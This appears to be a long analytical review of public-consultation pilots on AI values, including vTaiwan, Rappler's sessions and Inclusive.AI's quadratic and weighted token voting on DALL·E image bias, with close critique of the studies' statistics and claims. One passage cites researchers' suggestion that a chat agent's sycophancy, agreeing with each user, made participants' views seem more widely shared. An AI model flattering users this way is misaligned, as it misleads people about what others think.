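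The vote against AI making decisions in ethical dilemmas doesn't help here, because a refusal would leave the young man without advice. It also received only 138 votes, about half as many as each of the others.

### How divided was the youth cohort?

The team's analysts found the cohort split roughly in half between universal principles and adaptation to local conditions. That may describe people's general sympathies, but it leaves out how one-sided the cohort was when a statement put someone's rights at risk. A developer could act on "adapt to customs, but don't reduce anyone's rights" much more easily than on a report that opinion was evenly divided.

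The count of 2 firm-consensus statements out of 51 is also hard to reconcile with the published votes. Three of the four published statements reach the 70% threshold if passes are left out, and Devine and colleagues elsewhere count 59 statements instead of 51. The count of two may include passes, leave out statements that most people rejected, or come from an earlier stage of the vote.

If passes were counted, ten would have been enough to bring opposition to following abusive laws below 70%. A statement could then miss firm consensus because some people were unsure, even if few disagreed with the majority. So the figure of 2 out of 51 probably makes the cohort look more divided than it was.

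Claude's summary of the same discussion has the opposite problem. It makes adaptation to local conditions look more popular than the published votes do. The summary gave these totals for its three themes.

| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 | 77% |
| Adaptation to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 | 71% |
| Careful regulation | 12 | 186 | 13 | 93% |

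These can't be sums of votes, because one statement alone drew 207 disagreements, more than all three themes combined.

According to Claude's totals, adaptation had 71% support. But three published statements propose some form of it, on laws, religious traditions and women's rights, and they received 273 agreements and 508 disagreements in total, or 35% support. The unpublished statements in that theme may have been more popular. Still, someone at OpenAI who read only the totals could have concluded that young people broadly favored local answers, even though they had overwhelmingly rejected two of the most important examples.

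Claude also concluded that universal principles had the most consensus, which even its own figures don't support. That theme had the most agreements because it had the most statements, but it had a lower share of support than careful regulation. It averaged only about 11 agreements per statement, compared with 15 or more for each of the other themes.

Claude's suggestions for what to do next were better. It proposed basing AI's ethical principles on international human rights law, using cultural expertise to apply them locally, and limiting customization where "core" values were at stake. These suggestions fit the distinction between customs and rights, though the team doesn't report a vote on them.

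The difficulty would be deciding which values are core. International law only partly settles this, because governments can join a treaty with reservations. Saudi Arabia joined the United Nations convention on discrimination against women but reserved the right not to follow terms that conflict with Islamic law. A developer using the convention as its guide would still have to decide whether to respect that reservation, which raises the youth cohort's question again.

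### Letting users choose

The Taiwanese cohort agreed on far more of its statements, but participants at its face-to-face meeting were also divided over whether AI models should adapt their output to local conditions. Most agreed that users should be able to switch the output.

Devine and colleagues don't describe how switching would work. A chatbot might offer a button that shows how people in another country would answer, or a permanent setting for a legal system or cultural tradition. Either would let the Filipino nurse in Riyadh choose for herself instead of having OpenAI or the Saudi government choose for her.

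Letting each user select the kind of answers they get is a good compromise for many questions of taste and custom, but it works less well for rights. Many people never change a default setting, so the developer would still decide what most users saw. A government could also order the company to remove the option. The proposal leaves open whether a user should be able to choose answers that treat women as inferior. The youth cohort opposed answers that varied by country, but its published votes don't cover answers that each user selects.

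Another approach is to have several models with different outlooks, so that a community could use its own model instead of asking OpenAI for a setting that suited it. Peter Cui of vTaiwan writes for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that participants agreed on encouraging open-source AI so that diverse models could coexist. They also agreed that AI systems needed greater cultural sensitivity from development to deployment, and that big technology companies shouldn't monopolize the content of AI models.

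Rappler's news chatbot is a small example of this approach. Rappler told DW Akademie that the chatbot gave users a "unique Filipino and Asian perspective" on world events. People who open Rappler's app know whose stories they are getting, so it is more transparent than a global chatbot that changes its answers without telling users when it detects a Philippine address.

Filipinos have many perspectives, but Rappler's archive reflects the judgment of one newsroom. Supporters of a politician whom Rappler has investigated might not find their views in answers based on it. A government could also use an open-source model to build a chatbot that left out its opponents' views. Several models give people more choice only if they are free to use more than one.

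### Manipulated opinion in the Philippines

Someone has to find out what local opinion is, whether an AI model adapts to it or a user selects it. Rappler based its warning about manipulated surveys on the Global South's experience of social media, where authoritarian leaders had used what it called cyber armies and propaganda networks against journalists, activists and other independent voices. At a Rappler event in 2023, Maria Ressa said the Philippines had become a "guinea pig" for political manipulation, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Navigating an AI Future*.

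Money and family power both contribute to disinformation. VERA Files' *Study recommends community engagement plan as best strategy to combat disinformation* describes researchers' calls to confront local industries that produce disinformation for hire and to protect insiders who expose them. A New Mandala policy briefing (2021), based on a deliberative forum on disinformation, recommended stronger enforcement against political dynasties because a few families influenced the flow of information during elections. It also recommended education for marginalized communities in "news deserts", places with little or no local news. Rappler hoped to include people from these communities, who have fewer ways to check a false story.

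Generative AI has since made some of this work easier. *AI used for political influence campaign in Phl* (Mateo, 2025) describes an OpenAI report on an operation that used ChatGPT to produce large numbers of short comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Accounts on TikTok and Facebook posted the comments, most of which promoted the agenda of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s administration. Blog Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on AI-Generated Propaganda in the Philippines* links the operation to a local public relations firm, which allegedly generated thousands of comments.

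Someone determined to influence the results could have used ChatGPT, which asked the questions in Rappler's chat room, to write short answers in Taglish as well. Organizers of an online consultation in the Philippines might hope to receive such comments, and could easily take the casual language as a sign that ordinary people had written them.

Rappler's small private groups made fake participants easier to keep out, and meeting in person makes it very hard for one person to pose as twenty. But a campaign can also change what real people believe, which is a harder problem, and neither precaution helps with it.

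Suppose a network spends a year telling people that fact-checkers work for foreign governments. Rappler then asks eight people whether a chatbot should point out politicians' false claims, and six sincerely answer no. If Rappler discounted their answers, it would be deciding which citizens had been fooled. It would be especially open to criticism for this because it is a news organization with a strong interest in the subject.

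A fairer approach would be to accept the answers and ask for the reasons behind them. The moderator could then present evidence and arguments from both sides, let the group discuss them and repeat the question. If most people changed their minds, the first answer would have been a poor guide to what they wanted once they knew more. If they didn't, Rappler would have to report their opposition like any other result. Its moderators already asked follow-up questions, but its articles don't report answers from before and after a discussion.

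This approach can also be manipulated, since someone has to choose the evidence. Rappler could reduce the problem by publishing the material in advance and inviting critics to add to it. That would be less convenient than sending out a survey, but a survey would give people no chance to reconsider claims they had heard in a propaganda campaign.

Rappler doesn't describe an attack on its consultations, but this isn't very reassuring because OpenAI hadn't promised to follow the results, so people had little to gain from manipulating them. The incentive would be much stronger if a company let a public vote decide whether its chatbot could criticize a president. The president's supporters and opponents would both have a reason to organize, and fake accounts would be an obvious way to gain votes if each one received voting tokens.

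### What people reveal about their politics

Inclusive.AI asked participants about their party affiliation, and 15.76% of them, or about 29 people, declined to answer. Sharma and colleagues write that most of those who declined came from the Global South, where disclosing political ties can be risky.

That explanation is plausible, but the question itself may also have contributed. The published categories named only American parties. A supporter of an opposition party in Dhaka would have had to choose "other", which only about 7% of the sample did. She might have declined to answer because she was afraid, or because a question about American parties made no sense to her. The researchers could have separated these reasons by listing parties from each country and adding a choice such as "none of these apply where I live".

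Participants were willing to answer a more general question about politics, and many expressed discontent when they didn't have to name a party. About 58% disagreed that they were satisfied with the political climate in their country, while 23% agreed. The University of Illinois report doesn't separate the results by country, so Americans and Nigerians, for example, are counted together.

The subject of Inclusive.AI's experiment was fairly safe, since people rarely get into trouble for their opinions on how a nurse and a CEO are pictured. The researchers want to test more sensitive topics, including vaccines, immigration and presidential campaigns. Someone who hides her party affiliation in a short survey may also hide her opinion of how a chatbot should describe the president. If critics of a government stay silent more often than its supporters, the consultation will make the government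 look more popular than it is.

Sharma and colleagues gave participants pseudonyms and tried to keep personal data off the blockchain. But their design makes decision records permanent and transparent, so anyone can check the count. This is useful if people suspect the organizer of cheating. The same records could endanger participants if someone later connected pseudonyms with real people, perhaps after a change of government. For a vote on a president, an organizer might do better to destroy the individual records after an independent check, even though nobody could then repeat it.

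### Nurses, CEOs and local norms

Inclusive.AI participants who defended the stereotype of the female nurse cited different facts. One American said that 86% of nurses are women. A participant from the Global South wrote that all the nurses in their country were women, "so AI is right in my response."

The two participants agreed about the picture, but its accuracy depends on the country, and someone who types "a nurse" usually doesn't name a country. An image generator could use the worldwide share of women in nursing, which might be wrong for both participants, or it could use data on where the user lives. One of the four options on the ballot was to use additional information about the user, so the choice between global and local images was partly a choice about privacy.

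Even if everyone accepted the 86% figure, people could still disagree about what the generator should draw. A picture of one nurse has to show a man or a woman. If the generator always draws the more common case, all its nurses will be women, which exaggerates the real imbalance. To match the figure, it would have to draw a man about one time in seven, and a user who got that picture might think it was meant to make a point.

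Showing several images at once avoids much of this difficulty, and participants from both populations liked the idea. As in Taiwan, they wanted users to be able to choose. But some worried that tailoring images too closely to users' profiles would reduce their exposure to other cultures and races. If a user in a country where nearly all nurses are women always chose the familiar picture, a generator that learned from her choices might stop showing her male nurses. A few participants put fair representation ahead of statistical accuracy for ethical reasons.

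Sharma and colleagues are less convincing on how the populations differed. They write in their discussion that Americans were less tolerant of images showing nurses as women. But they report in their results that neither population opposed stereotypes outright, and the American they quote on the subject said it "makes sense that the nurse is a woman" and wanted AI to challenge the stereotype only when a user asked.

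The supposed contrast in social norms, based on comments about how close the nurse stood to the CEO, is also doubtful, because the University of Illinois report's table of themes lists "Appropriateness" for the United States too. The Americans may have meant something different by it, but the report doesn't explain the entry.

The table has twelve themes for the Global South and eight for the United States. Four have the same name in both lists: balancing stereotypes, control over the image, the use of training data, and backgrounds or tools that suit the person shown. The table doesn't give the number of people who raised each theme, so one person's remark could count as much as a concern that many people shared. That makes it weak evidence of cultural differences, and it is weaker still because all the American participants were blind.

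One of the quotations also differs between publications. In the 2026 article, a participant from the Global South defends stereotypes and adds, "I see almost 100% of nurses are women." The 2023 report prints the same comment without that sentence and doesn't mark an omission. The researchers may have shortened the comment for the earlier report, but the omitted sentence turns a general remark about what users want into a claim about local conditions.

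Participants gave the AI agent scattered views, but in group discussions they were more careful and disagreed more. Sharma and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, may explain the difference. If an agent agrees with one person that nurses are naturally shown as women and with another that they needn't be, both may think that most people share their view.

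A conversation between the two groups could have corrected that impression. But the experiment ran in separate rounds and divided its discussion forums by voting condition, so participants in Bangladesh or Nigeria probably never had to explain their view of the picture to the blind participants in the United States.

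## Quadratic and weighted voting in Inclusive.AI

Each Inclusive.AI forum led to a separate vote with its own rules. Everyone chose among the same four options for DALL·E, but some people received more voting tokens than others, and the software counted the tokens in two ways. The researchers wanted to see whether the rules changed what people chose and how democratic they found the vote.

### From the chat to the ballot

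Web3Auth, an outside login service, created a cryptographic wallet for each participant. The wallet held the keys for signing messages, and the signatures let the platform confirm that a vote came from a registered account.

Participants answered yes, no or maybe to the opening question about the picture of the nurse and the CEO, and the AI agent then asked follow-up questions. It might have asked someone who called the picture unfair whether she objected to the nurse's gender or the CEO's. The agent could also explain the voting method, which probably helped people who had never used quadratic voting.

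In the forum that followed, people could pick a suggested topic if they didn't know what to discuss. They then opened a proposal titled "Update Current AI Model" and divided their tokens among its four options. Snapshot, a voting service popular with DAOs, counted the signed votes. The team set up a separate Snapshot page for each condition.

Sharma and colleagues write that they derived the four options from participants' conversations. But both rounds used the same four, so nothing the blind participants said in round 2 could change their ballot. The ballot also had no option for showing several images at once, which participants in both rounds had asked for. Someone who wanted that had to vote for the closest alternative, which might be adding tags to a request, and their tokens then counted as support for tags.

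### How decentralized was the vote?

Members of a DAO can often propose changes as well as vote on them. In Inclusive.AI, the researchers chose the subject, recruited the voters, prepared the proposal and set the counting rules. They also minted the voting tokens, meaning they created them and credited them to people's wallets, using small programs on a blockchain. Anyone who can mint tokens can change the balance of voting power, so participants had to trust the researchers to distribute the tokens as planned.

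The University of Illinois report is inconsistent about who could make proposals. One passage says everyone could propose and vote, but another says the team had reserved proposals for "AI actors", apparently meaning developers. Only the second version appears in the 2026 article, and it fits the experiment better because every group voted on the same prepared proposal.

The voting was decentralized mainly in that outsiders can check the record of the vote. Sharma and colleagues write that the platform records votes and proposals on a blockchain, but the University of Illinois report describes Snapshot as a tool for "offchain governance", in which people vote outside the blockchain at little or no cost. Either way, a signature proves which wallet voted but not who was using it.

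The result was advisory, because no program connected it to DALL·E and only OpenAI could change the model. An ordinary survey website could have run the same ballot to the same effect. A blockchain's tamper-resistant record is more useful when voters suspect the organizer of changing the count. Participants who expressed doubts questioned whether developers would act on the result, which a blockchain can't ensure.

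### How tokens become votes

The researchers often call weighted voting "ranked voting", which normally means something else. Snapshot's *Voting types*, in its user guide, explains the difference. In ranked-choice voting, people put the options in order, and the software repeatedly eliminates the least popular option until one has a majority. In weighted voting, which Inclusive.AI used, people divide their tokens among the options, and the software adds up the tokens.

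Under quadratic voting, the first vote for an option costs one token, the second costs three more and the third five more, so that n votes cost n squared tokens in total. The number of votes a person gets is therefore a square root:

Votes for an option = √(tokens the person spends on it)

A voter who puts 100 tokens on one option gets 10 votes. If she puts 25 tokens on each of the four options, she gets 5 votes for each.

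In the usual version of quadratic voting, the software adds up everyone's votes for each option. MACI's *The quadratic vote tallying circuit*, the documentation for another blockchain voting system, describes this version. Snapshot also squares each option's total and then converts the results into shares of all the tokens.

In the guide's example, Alice puts 9 tokens on option A, Bob puts 4 on option B, and Maria and John each put 1 on B. Under weighted voting, A wins 9 to 6. Quadratic voting takes the square root of each voter's tokens, so A gets 3 votes and B wins with 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Snapshot then squares these totals to get 9 and 16, and reports the result as 36% to 64%.

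The extra squaring never changes the winner, but it widens the margin. Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each, and seven put all of theirs on one option while three put all of theirs on another. The square roots add up to 70 votes and 30 votes, in proportion to the number of people on each side, but Snapshot would report 84% to 16%. If Inclusive.AI used this standard setting, its results page could have made a minority look smaller than it was, even though the team chose the method partly to give minorities more influence.

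The unequal condition gave 20% of the participants 80% of the tokens. In a vote with 20 people and 2,000 tokens, for example, the four large holders could back one option with 1,600 tokens while the sixteen small holders backed another with 400.

| | Four large holders | Sixteen small holders |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per person | 400 | 25 |
| Result with weighted counting | 1,600 | 400 |
| Votes per person with quadratic counting | 20 | 5 |
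| Result with quadratic counting | 80 | 80 |
| Result with one vote per person | 4 | 16 |

The large holders win easily under weighted counting but tie under quadratic counting. A tie occurs whenever a fraction p of N voters shares a fraction 1 − p of T tokens equally and the other voters share the rest equally, because each side then gets √(p(1 − p)NT) votes. The result would also be a tie if 10% of the voters held 90% of the tokens.

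Quadratic counting therefore reduces the large holders' advantage but doesn't remove it. Each large holder still has four times as many votes as a small holder, and the sixteen small holders, who make up 80% of the voters, can't win even when they all agree.

### Does quadratic voting help a minority?

The strongest argument for quadratic voting applies when people vote on several questions. Suppose eleven people each get 100 tokens to spend on ten questions about an AI model. Three blind voters care most about image descriptions and spend 81 tokens each on that question, which gives them nine votes each. The other eight oppose them on it and spend 10 tokens on every question, which gives them about 3.2 votes each. The blind voters, who are the most affected, win by 27 votes to about 25. If each person had one vote on the question, they would lose by 8 to 3.

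Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon uses quadratic voting roughly this way. According to Gitcoin's *quadratic voting*, judges and citizens divide voice credits among many competing civic technology projects. Someone who cares about only one project can spend heavily on it and give up influence over the rest.

Inclusive.AI participants voted on only one question, and leftover tokens had no other use. A person who cared deeply about the answer had no more tokens to vote with than someone who barely cared. The most she could do was put all her tokens on one option, which gives less of an advantage under quadratic counting than under weighted counting.

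For example, ten voters have 100 tokens each. Four put everything on option 1, and six split their tokens equally between options 2 and 3. Under weighted counting, option 1 wins with 400 tokens to 300 for each of the others. Under quadratic counting, option 1 gets only 40 votes and the others get about 42 each, so the minority with a strong preference loses. This is the opposite of what the researchers expected quadratic voting to do for such minorities, though many people would prefer this outcome because six of the ten voters gave option 1 nothing.

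Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write that quadratic voting gave marginalized people in their study significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. The experiment can't show this, because no group voted that way. The researchers considered adding other methods, such as letting each person choose a single option, but decided this would require too many participants. Everyone in each vote also belonged to a group the researchers considered underserved, so marginalized voters had no dominant group to outvote.

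The researchers also had a reasonable motive for testing unequal tokens. If a decision mainly affects blind people, perhaps they should have more say in it. But quadratic counting would partly cancel this advantage, since four times as many tokens give only twice as many votes. The experiment didn't test the idea directly, because everyone in round 2 was blind and the extra tokens couldn't favor blind people over sighted ones. The design instead treated the large holders as "early adopters", so participants in this condition judged unequal power without what is probably the best argument for it.

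### Fake accounts and borrowed ones

Quadratic voting favors many small contributions over one large one, which gives a large token holder a reason to pose as several people. A voter who spends 100 tokens from one account gets 10 votes. If she splits the tokens equally among four accounts, each account can spend 25 tokens and get 5 votes, for a total of 20. Dividing tokens equally among k accounts multiplies the votes by √k. Under weighted voting, splitting the tokens doesn't increase her voting power, because the accounts still hold 100 tokens between them.

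Snapshot warns users about this and tells them to combine quadratic voting with protection against fake accounts, known as Sybil resistance.

Inclusive.AI handed out the tokens itself, so the easier way to cheat was to register more than once. Four accounts with 100 new tokens each would give one person 400 tokens instead of 100 under weighted voting, or 40 votes instead of 10 under quadratic voting, which is four times the influence in both cases. An organizer who gives tokens to every account therefore needs identity checks under either rule.

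The $40 gift card gave people a reason to register twice even if they didn't care about the vote. In a group of 18, one duplicate would have been more than 5% of the voters. Sharma and colleagues don't report finding any duplicates, but they would have been hard to detect with email sign-up.

Identity checks also can't stop real people from dividing tokens among themselves to gain votes. If tokens are transferable, someone with 400 can keep 100 and give 100 to each of three friends. Together they then have 40 votes instead of 20, and all four would pass a passport check. The University of Illinois report acknowledges that a black market in votes is hard to suppress. It adds that organizers could prevent trading by having language models simulate the voters, though this would defeat much of the purpose of consulting real people.

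### What participants did with their tokens

The two voting methods and two token distributions made four conditions. The researchers ran all four in round 1, with people from the Global South, and again in round 2, with blind people in the United States.

The table shows the average share of tokens that people in each group gave to each option.

| Group | People | 1. Keep the model | 2. Use more user information | 3. Track preferences | 4. Add flags and tags |
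|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16.3% | 16.0% | 32.2% | 25.8% |
| Round 1, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9.0% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 26.5% |
| Round 1, weighted, equal | 27 | 14.8% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Round 1, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11.3% | 28.0% | 30.1% | 23.4% |
| Round 2, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12.1% | 21.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Round 2, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 10.8% | 21.0% | 32.1% | 34.4% |
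| Round 2, weighted, equal | 18 | 5.3% | 17.7% | 36.3% | 40.7% |
| Round 2, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 10.7% | 27.8% | 38.1% | 22.3% |

The option to keep the current model received the smallest share of tokens in seven of the eight groups, and never more than about a sixth. Three of the four options proposed a change, so together they would have received most of the tokens even if people had voted at random. Still, few participants seem to have wanted DALL·E to stay as it was.

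Sharma and colleagues used multivariate analysis of variance to test whether the voting method affected the four shares taken together. The main statistic, Pillai's trace, runs here from 0, when the groups' averages are identical, to 1. In round 1 it was 0.11 for the voting method, with a p-value of 0.02. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. In round 2 it was 0.06, with a p-value of 0.37, which is not clear evidence of an effect.

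The distribution of tokens had no significant effect in either round, with p-values of 0.63 and 0.40. Unequal power could still do harm, because the test measured how people divided whatever tokens they had. Someone with 400 tokens may divide them in the same proportions as she would divide 25, but her 400 tokens count for much more.

Most of the difference in round 1 was in option 2, using more information about the user, which received about 27% of the tokens under weighted voting but only 15% under quadratic voting. This is a little surprising, because quadratic voting favors spreading tokens across options, which should help an option that few voters rank first. In round 2 the gap narrowed to 23% versus 21%.

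The shares in each round 1 group add up to only 84–93%, probably because some people left tokens unspent or didn't complete the ballot. Under quadratic voting, option 2 lost about 11 percentage points, but the other three options together gained only about 5, so about 6 points went to no option. Part of the apparent effect of the voting method may therefore be that more people under the quadratic rule didn't use all their tokens, perhaps because they found it confusing.

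The result is also fragile. The researchers ran four such tests, two in each round. Even if neither the method nor the distribution mattered, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. When the researchers allowed the two factors to interact, the p-value for the method in round 1 rose to 0.11. This was partly because their coding of the conditions limited that comparison of the two methods to the unequal groups, about half the sample.

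The same analysis gave a p-value of 0.08 for the distribution of tokens in round 2. Sharma and colleagues call this significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result comes from comparing two groups of 18 people who used weighted voting. The group with equal tokens gave 41% to flags and tags, while the group with unequal tokens gave 22%. The difference is large enough to be worth testing again with more people, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

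### Did the rules change the winner?

According to the University of Illinois report, different voting rules "led to different winning outcomes". The average shares from round 1 give little support for this, since tracking and applying users' preferences came first in all four groups. In round 2, flags and tags came first in three groups, and tracking preferences came first in the fourth, which used weighted voting with unequal tokens.

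These averages count each participant's choices equally, even if one person had sixteen times as many tokens as another, so they aren't election results. They match the official count only when everyone has the same number of tokens, spends them all and votes under the weighted rule. In the unequal groups, about four or five people held 80% of the tokens, and the winner could depend almost entirely on them.

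So the official totals may well have produced different winners, but it would be hard to attribute the difference to the voting rules. If tracking preferences won in one group and flags won in another, the few large token holders in each group may simply have had different tastes. Each condition held only one vote per round, too few to separate the effect of the rule from the luck of who received the tokens.

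The researchers could investigate this by counting the ballots they already have under both rules and checking whether the winner changes. For the unequal condition, they could assign the large token holdings to different voters thousands of times and record how often each option wins. This would isolate the effect of counting, but it wouldn't show how people might change their ballots under another rule. The team has put its research data online, so others could try this.

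Of the two leading options, tracking preferences would require OpenAI to collect and store information about what users like, while flags would let users state what they want in each request. A voter concerned about privacy could accept flags but strongly object to tracking. If four people with most of the tokens can decide the outcome, the other voters have good reason to question it, even if the blockchain records it accurately.

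### How participants rated the vote

On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.23 to the statement that the process was enjoyable or meaningful. They were slightly less confident that it would produce a decision about bias that reflected public consensus (5.80). At the start, the team had stressed the importance of their involvement, which may have encouraged generous answers.

Participants gave an average rating of 4.14 on a five-point scale to the statement that the voting method was a meaningful way to include their voice. The researchers then compared ratings between conditions, using questions about the vote itself and ten scores based on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that measures democracy in countries.

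| Rating | Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voting method was fair | Quadratic minus weighted | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | Quadratic minus weighted | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Participatory democracy | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Liberal democracy | Quadratic minus weighted | −0.21 | 0.059 |
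| Electoral democracy | Equal minus 20/80 | +0.28 | 0.001 |
| The distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes | Equal minus 20/80 | −0.97 | Below 0.001 |

People who used quadratic voting found their method fairer, but they gave lower ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties. Sharma and colleagues report the lower ratings in their results but mention only the favorable ones in their discussion, which therefore gives too positive a view of quadratic voting.

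The V-Dem scores are hard to interpret here. One of them concerned judicial constraints on the executive, which makes sense for a country, but a vote on an image generator involves no judges or government. Participants may have answered based on their general feelings about the session or about politics at home. The researchers treat high scores as confirmation that the process was democratic, but participants who enjoyed the hour online could give high scores even if the process lacked important democratic features.

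Another problem is that quadratic and weighted voting were compared on 13 ratings of the process and 10 V-Dem scores, or 23 measures in total. If the voting method had no effect, chance alone would still produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average. There were four, but the ratings are related, so a few unusually enthusiastic or irritated people in one group could have moved several of them together.

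A strict correction for 23 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002. None of the differences between quadratic and weighted voting is significant at that level, in either direction, but the table's two differences between equal and unequal tokens are. The evidence that people prefer equal power is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they prefer quadratic voting.

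Sharma and colleagues were most enthusiastic about combining quadratic voting with equal tokens. The combination raised the rating for including people's voice by 0.62 points more than the two features' separate effects would predict (p = 0.003). This p-value narrowly misses the strict threshold, and the effect deserves another test. The gain for deliberative democracy was similar, at 0.60 points, but its p-value of 0.033 is much less convincing after so many comparisons.

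Some of the published figures also contradict the text. The researchers write that people with equal tokens found the process more decisive and better at maintaining order, but the coefficients for both ratings are negative, which would normally mean the opposite. They also write that quadratic voting was better at maintaining order, but that coefficient is negative too. They may have reversed the scale for these questions, but they don't explain this, so it is safer not to rely on those results.

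One participant who used quadratic voting called it among the fairest experiences of its kind and liked being able to give each option a weighted value. Another said that dividing up votes helped them consider the strengths and weaknesses of each option. Weighted voting also lets people divide their votes and give options different weights. Many participants may have been comparing the platform with ordinary elections, in which they can mark only one candidate, and may have liked dividing their tokens without having any opinion about the square-root rule in quadratic voting.

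Each participant used only one voting method, so none could compare the two directly. The researchers could have let participants vote under both rules, in random order, and shown them how each would count the same ballot. The researchers would then have learned whether participants still preferred quadratic voting after seeing how it changed the result.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that their process can satisfy people more than letting an AI company decide alone. That may be true, but the experiment had no group that read OpenAI's decision and rated it. A more demanding test would compare the process with an online discussion followed by an ordinary vote, to show whether the tokens, wallets and quadratic voting added anything.

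### A second experiment with a political video

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) used Inclusive.AI again in *Aligning AI with Public Values* to study how AI should interpret political videos. They interviewed ten American journalists and recruited 114 US residents for the vote. The follow-up provides no evidence about other countries, but it is another test of the voting rules, on a more contentious subject.

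The 114 participants discussed GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. The journalists had found the model's account factually accurate but complained that it left out the conflict and personal attacks. The participants then had 48 hours to vote on whether to keep the model, provide more specific facts, collect feedback from users or analyze the speakers' emotions. The experiment used the same four combinations of voting method and token distribution as before.

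| Condition | People | Keep the model | More specific facts | User feedback | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8.1% | 43.0% | 15.2% | 26.0% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 11.9% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 30.8% |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 11.9% | 39.4% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14.0% | 40.4% | 18.8% | 24.2% |

More specific facts ranked first and emotions second in every group. Facts received about 38% of the tokens under quadratic voting and 40% under weighted voting. Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influenced outcomes, but these averages suggest that preferences were stable. The main results don't include a test like the one in the first experiment of whether the method changed how people divided their tokens.

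The researchers also write that early adopters with 80% of the tokens narrowed the gap between user feedback and emotions. The gap between the averages did shrink, from 10 percentage points to 5 under weighted voting. But these averages again count everyone equally, so they can't show the extra influence of people with more tokens. Measuring that influence would require the official totals.

The researchers write that the public, unlike the journalists, favored "emotional neutrality". That summary fits poorly with the vote, in which analyzing the speakers' emotions received between 24% and 31% of the tokens. Participants apparently wanted the AI to describe a heated argument accurately, which it can do in a neutral tone. The public and the journalists may have agreed on this more than the summary suggests.

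The researchers also compared participants by party. Republicans seemed less likely than Democrats to choose specific facts (p = 0.084) and more likely to choose user feedback (p = 0.054), but only about 25 participants were Republicans. The paper's discussion section presents these differences as findings, though neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Equal tokens again raised ratings of political equality, by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). Because this agrees with the first experiment, it is the most dependable result of the two studies. It is also fairly intuitive, since people who know that everyone has the same number of tokens are more likely to say that everyone is equal.

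The results for quadratic voting were less consistent. The voting process received average ratings of 3.89 for quadratic voting with equal tokens, 4.17 for quadratic voting with unequal tokens, and 3.96 and 3.93 for the two weighted conditions. Quadratic voting with equal tokens, which the researchers had favored after the first experiment, had the lowest average, although the differences were small. One participant explained why unequal tokens might bother people less under the quadratic rule, saying that even if someone else had more tokens, only the square root would count.

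Sharma and colleagues also report that combining quadratic voting with equal tokens increased trust in the process and reduced concern about unexpected outcomes. They give a large coefficient for the combination (1.15, p = 0.002) but don't make clear which rating it describes. If it describes concern, a positive coefficient would normally mean that the combination increased concern.

As in the first experiment, some participants doubted that developers would implement the result. The researchers suggest government guidelines and later audits to check whether developers do.

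## What was done with the results

Only OpenAI could put the pilots' results into its models, and it hadn't committed to doing so. In vTaiwan's usual process, by contrast, people discussed a problem with the officials who would write the rules.

### The Uber consultation and its limits

In 2015, Taiwan's government was working out how to regulate Uber, whose drivers carried paying passengers without taxi licenses. After the Polis vote, vTaiwan held a livestreamed meeting where Uber, the taxi industry and officials discussed the points voters agreed on. The next year, the transport ministry drew on the results when it created a new category of taxi that passengers could hail by app and that didn't have to be yellow.

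The consultation had helped the government write rules that many people could accept, but Uber didn't accept them and kept using drivers without taxi licenses. It suspended its service in February 2017 after the government raised the fines, then returned two months later in partnership with car rental companies. In 2019 the ministry tightened the rental rules too, which pushed Uber's drivers toward becoming taxi drivers.

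vTaiwan's influence also depended on the government's goodwill. Ministers never had to adopt its results, and its volunteers needed officials who were willing to bring them a question and work with the answer. After about 2018, the government used vTaiwan much less for major decisions.

Taiwan has since used similar methods on AI. In March 2024, its Ministry of Digital Affairs texted randomly chosen people to invite them to an online assembly on AI and the integrity of information, and about 450 took part. vTaiwan held its own consultation on AI regulation that December, about a year before the legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act. Legislators therefore had time to use the results, but finding out whether they did would require comparing participants' proposals with the changes between drafts of the law.

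Devine and colleagues similarly proposed a follow-up to Recursive Public in which several communities, including young people, experts and a company's staff, would consider one concrete decision and have limited power over it. They also urged OpenAI to stay in touch with the pilot's participants and offered to arrange this.

The result would have been much easier to follow if these groups had focused on a single decision, such as whether ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries. OpenAI could have announced its decision and its reasons, and anyone could then have checked whether ChatGPT followed the decision by asking it the same question in two countries.

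### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In January 2024, OpenAI gave its new Collective Alignment team two main tasks. The team would build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and encoding it in OpenAI's systems. It would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that used their prototypes to steer models.

That May, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. Public input could now lead to changes in a published text, and people could see those changes by comparing versions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI said it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and that early insights had "directly informed some modifications" to the document.

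OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account in August. OpenAI had recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. The 18 countries other than the United States averaged about 37 people each, too few to say much about opinion in any one of them.

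Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. This is a reasonable compromise for people who read English comfortably but find it hard to write. It excludes people who can't read English, including many of those Rappler had tried to reach with spoken sessions.

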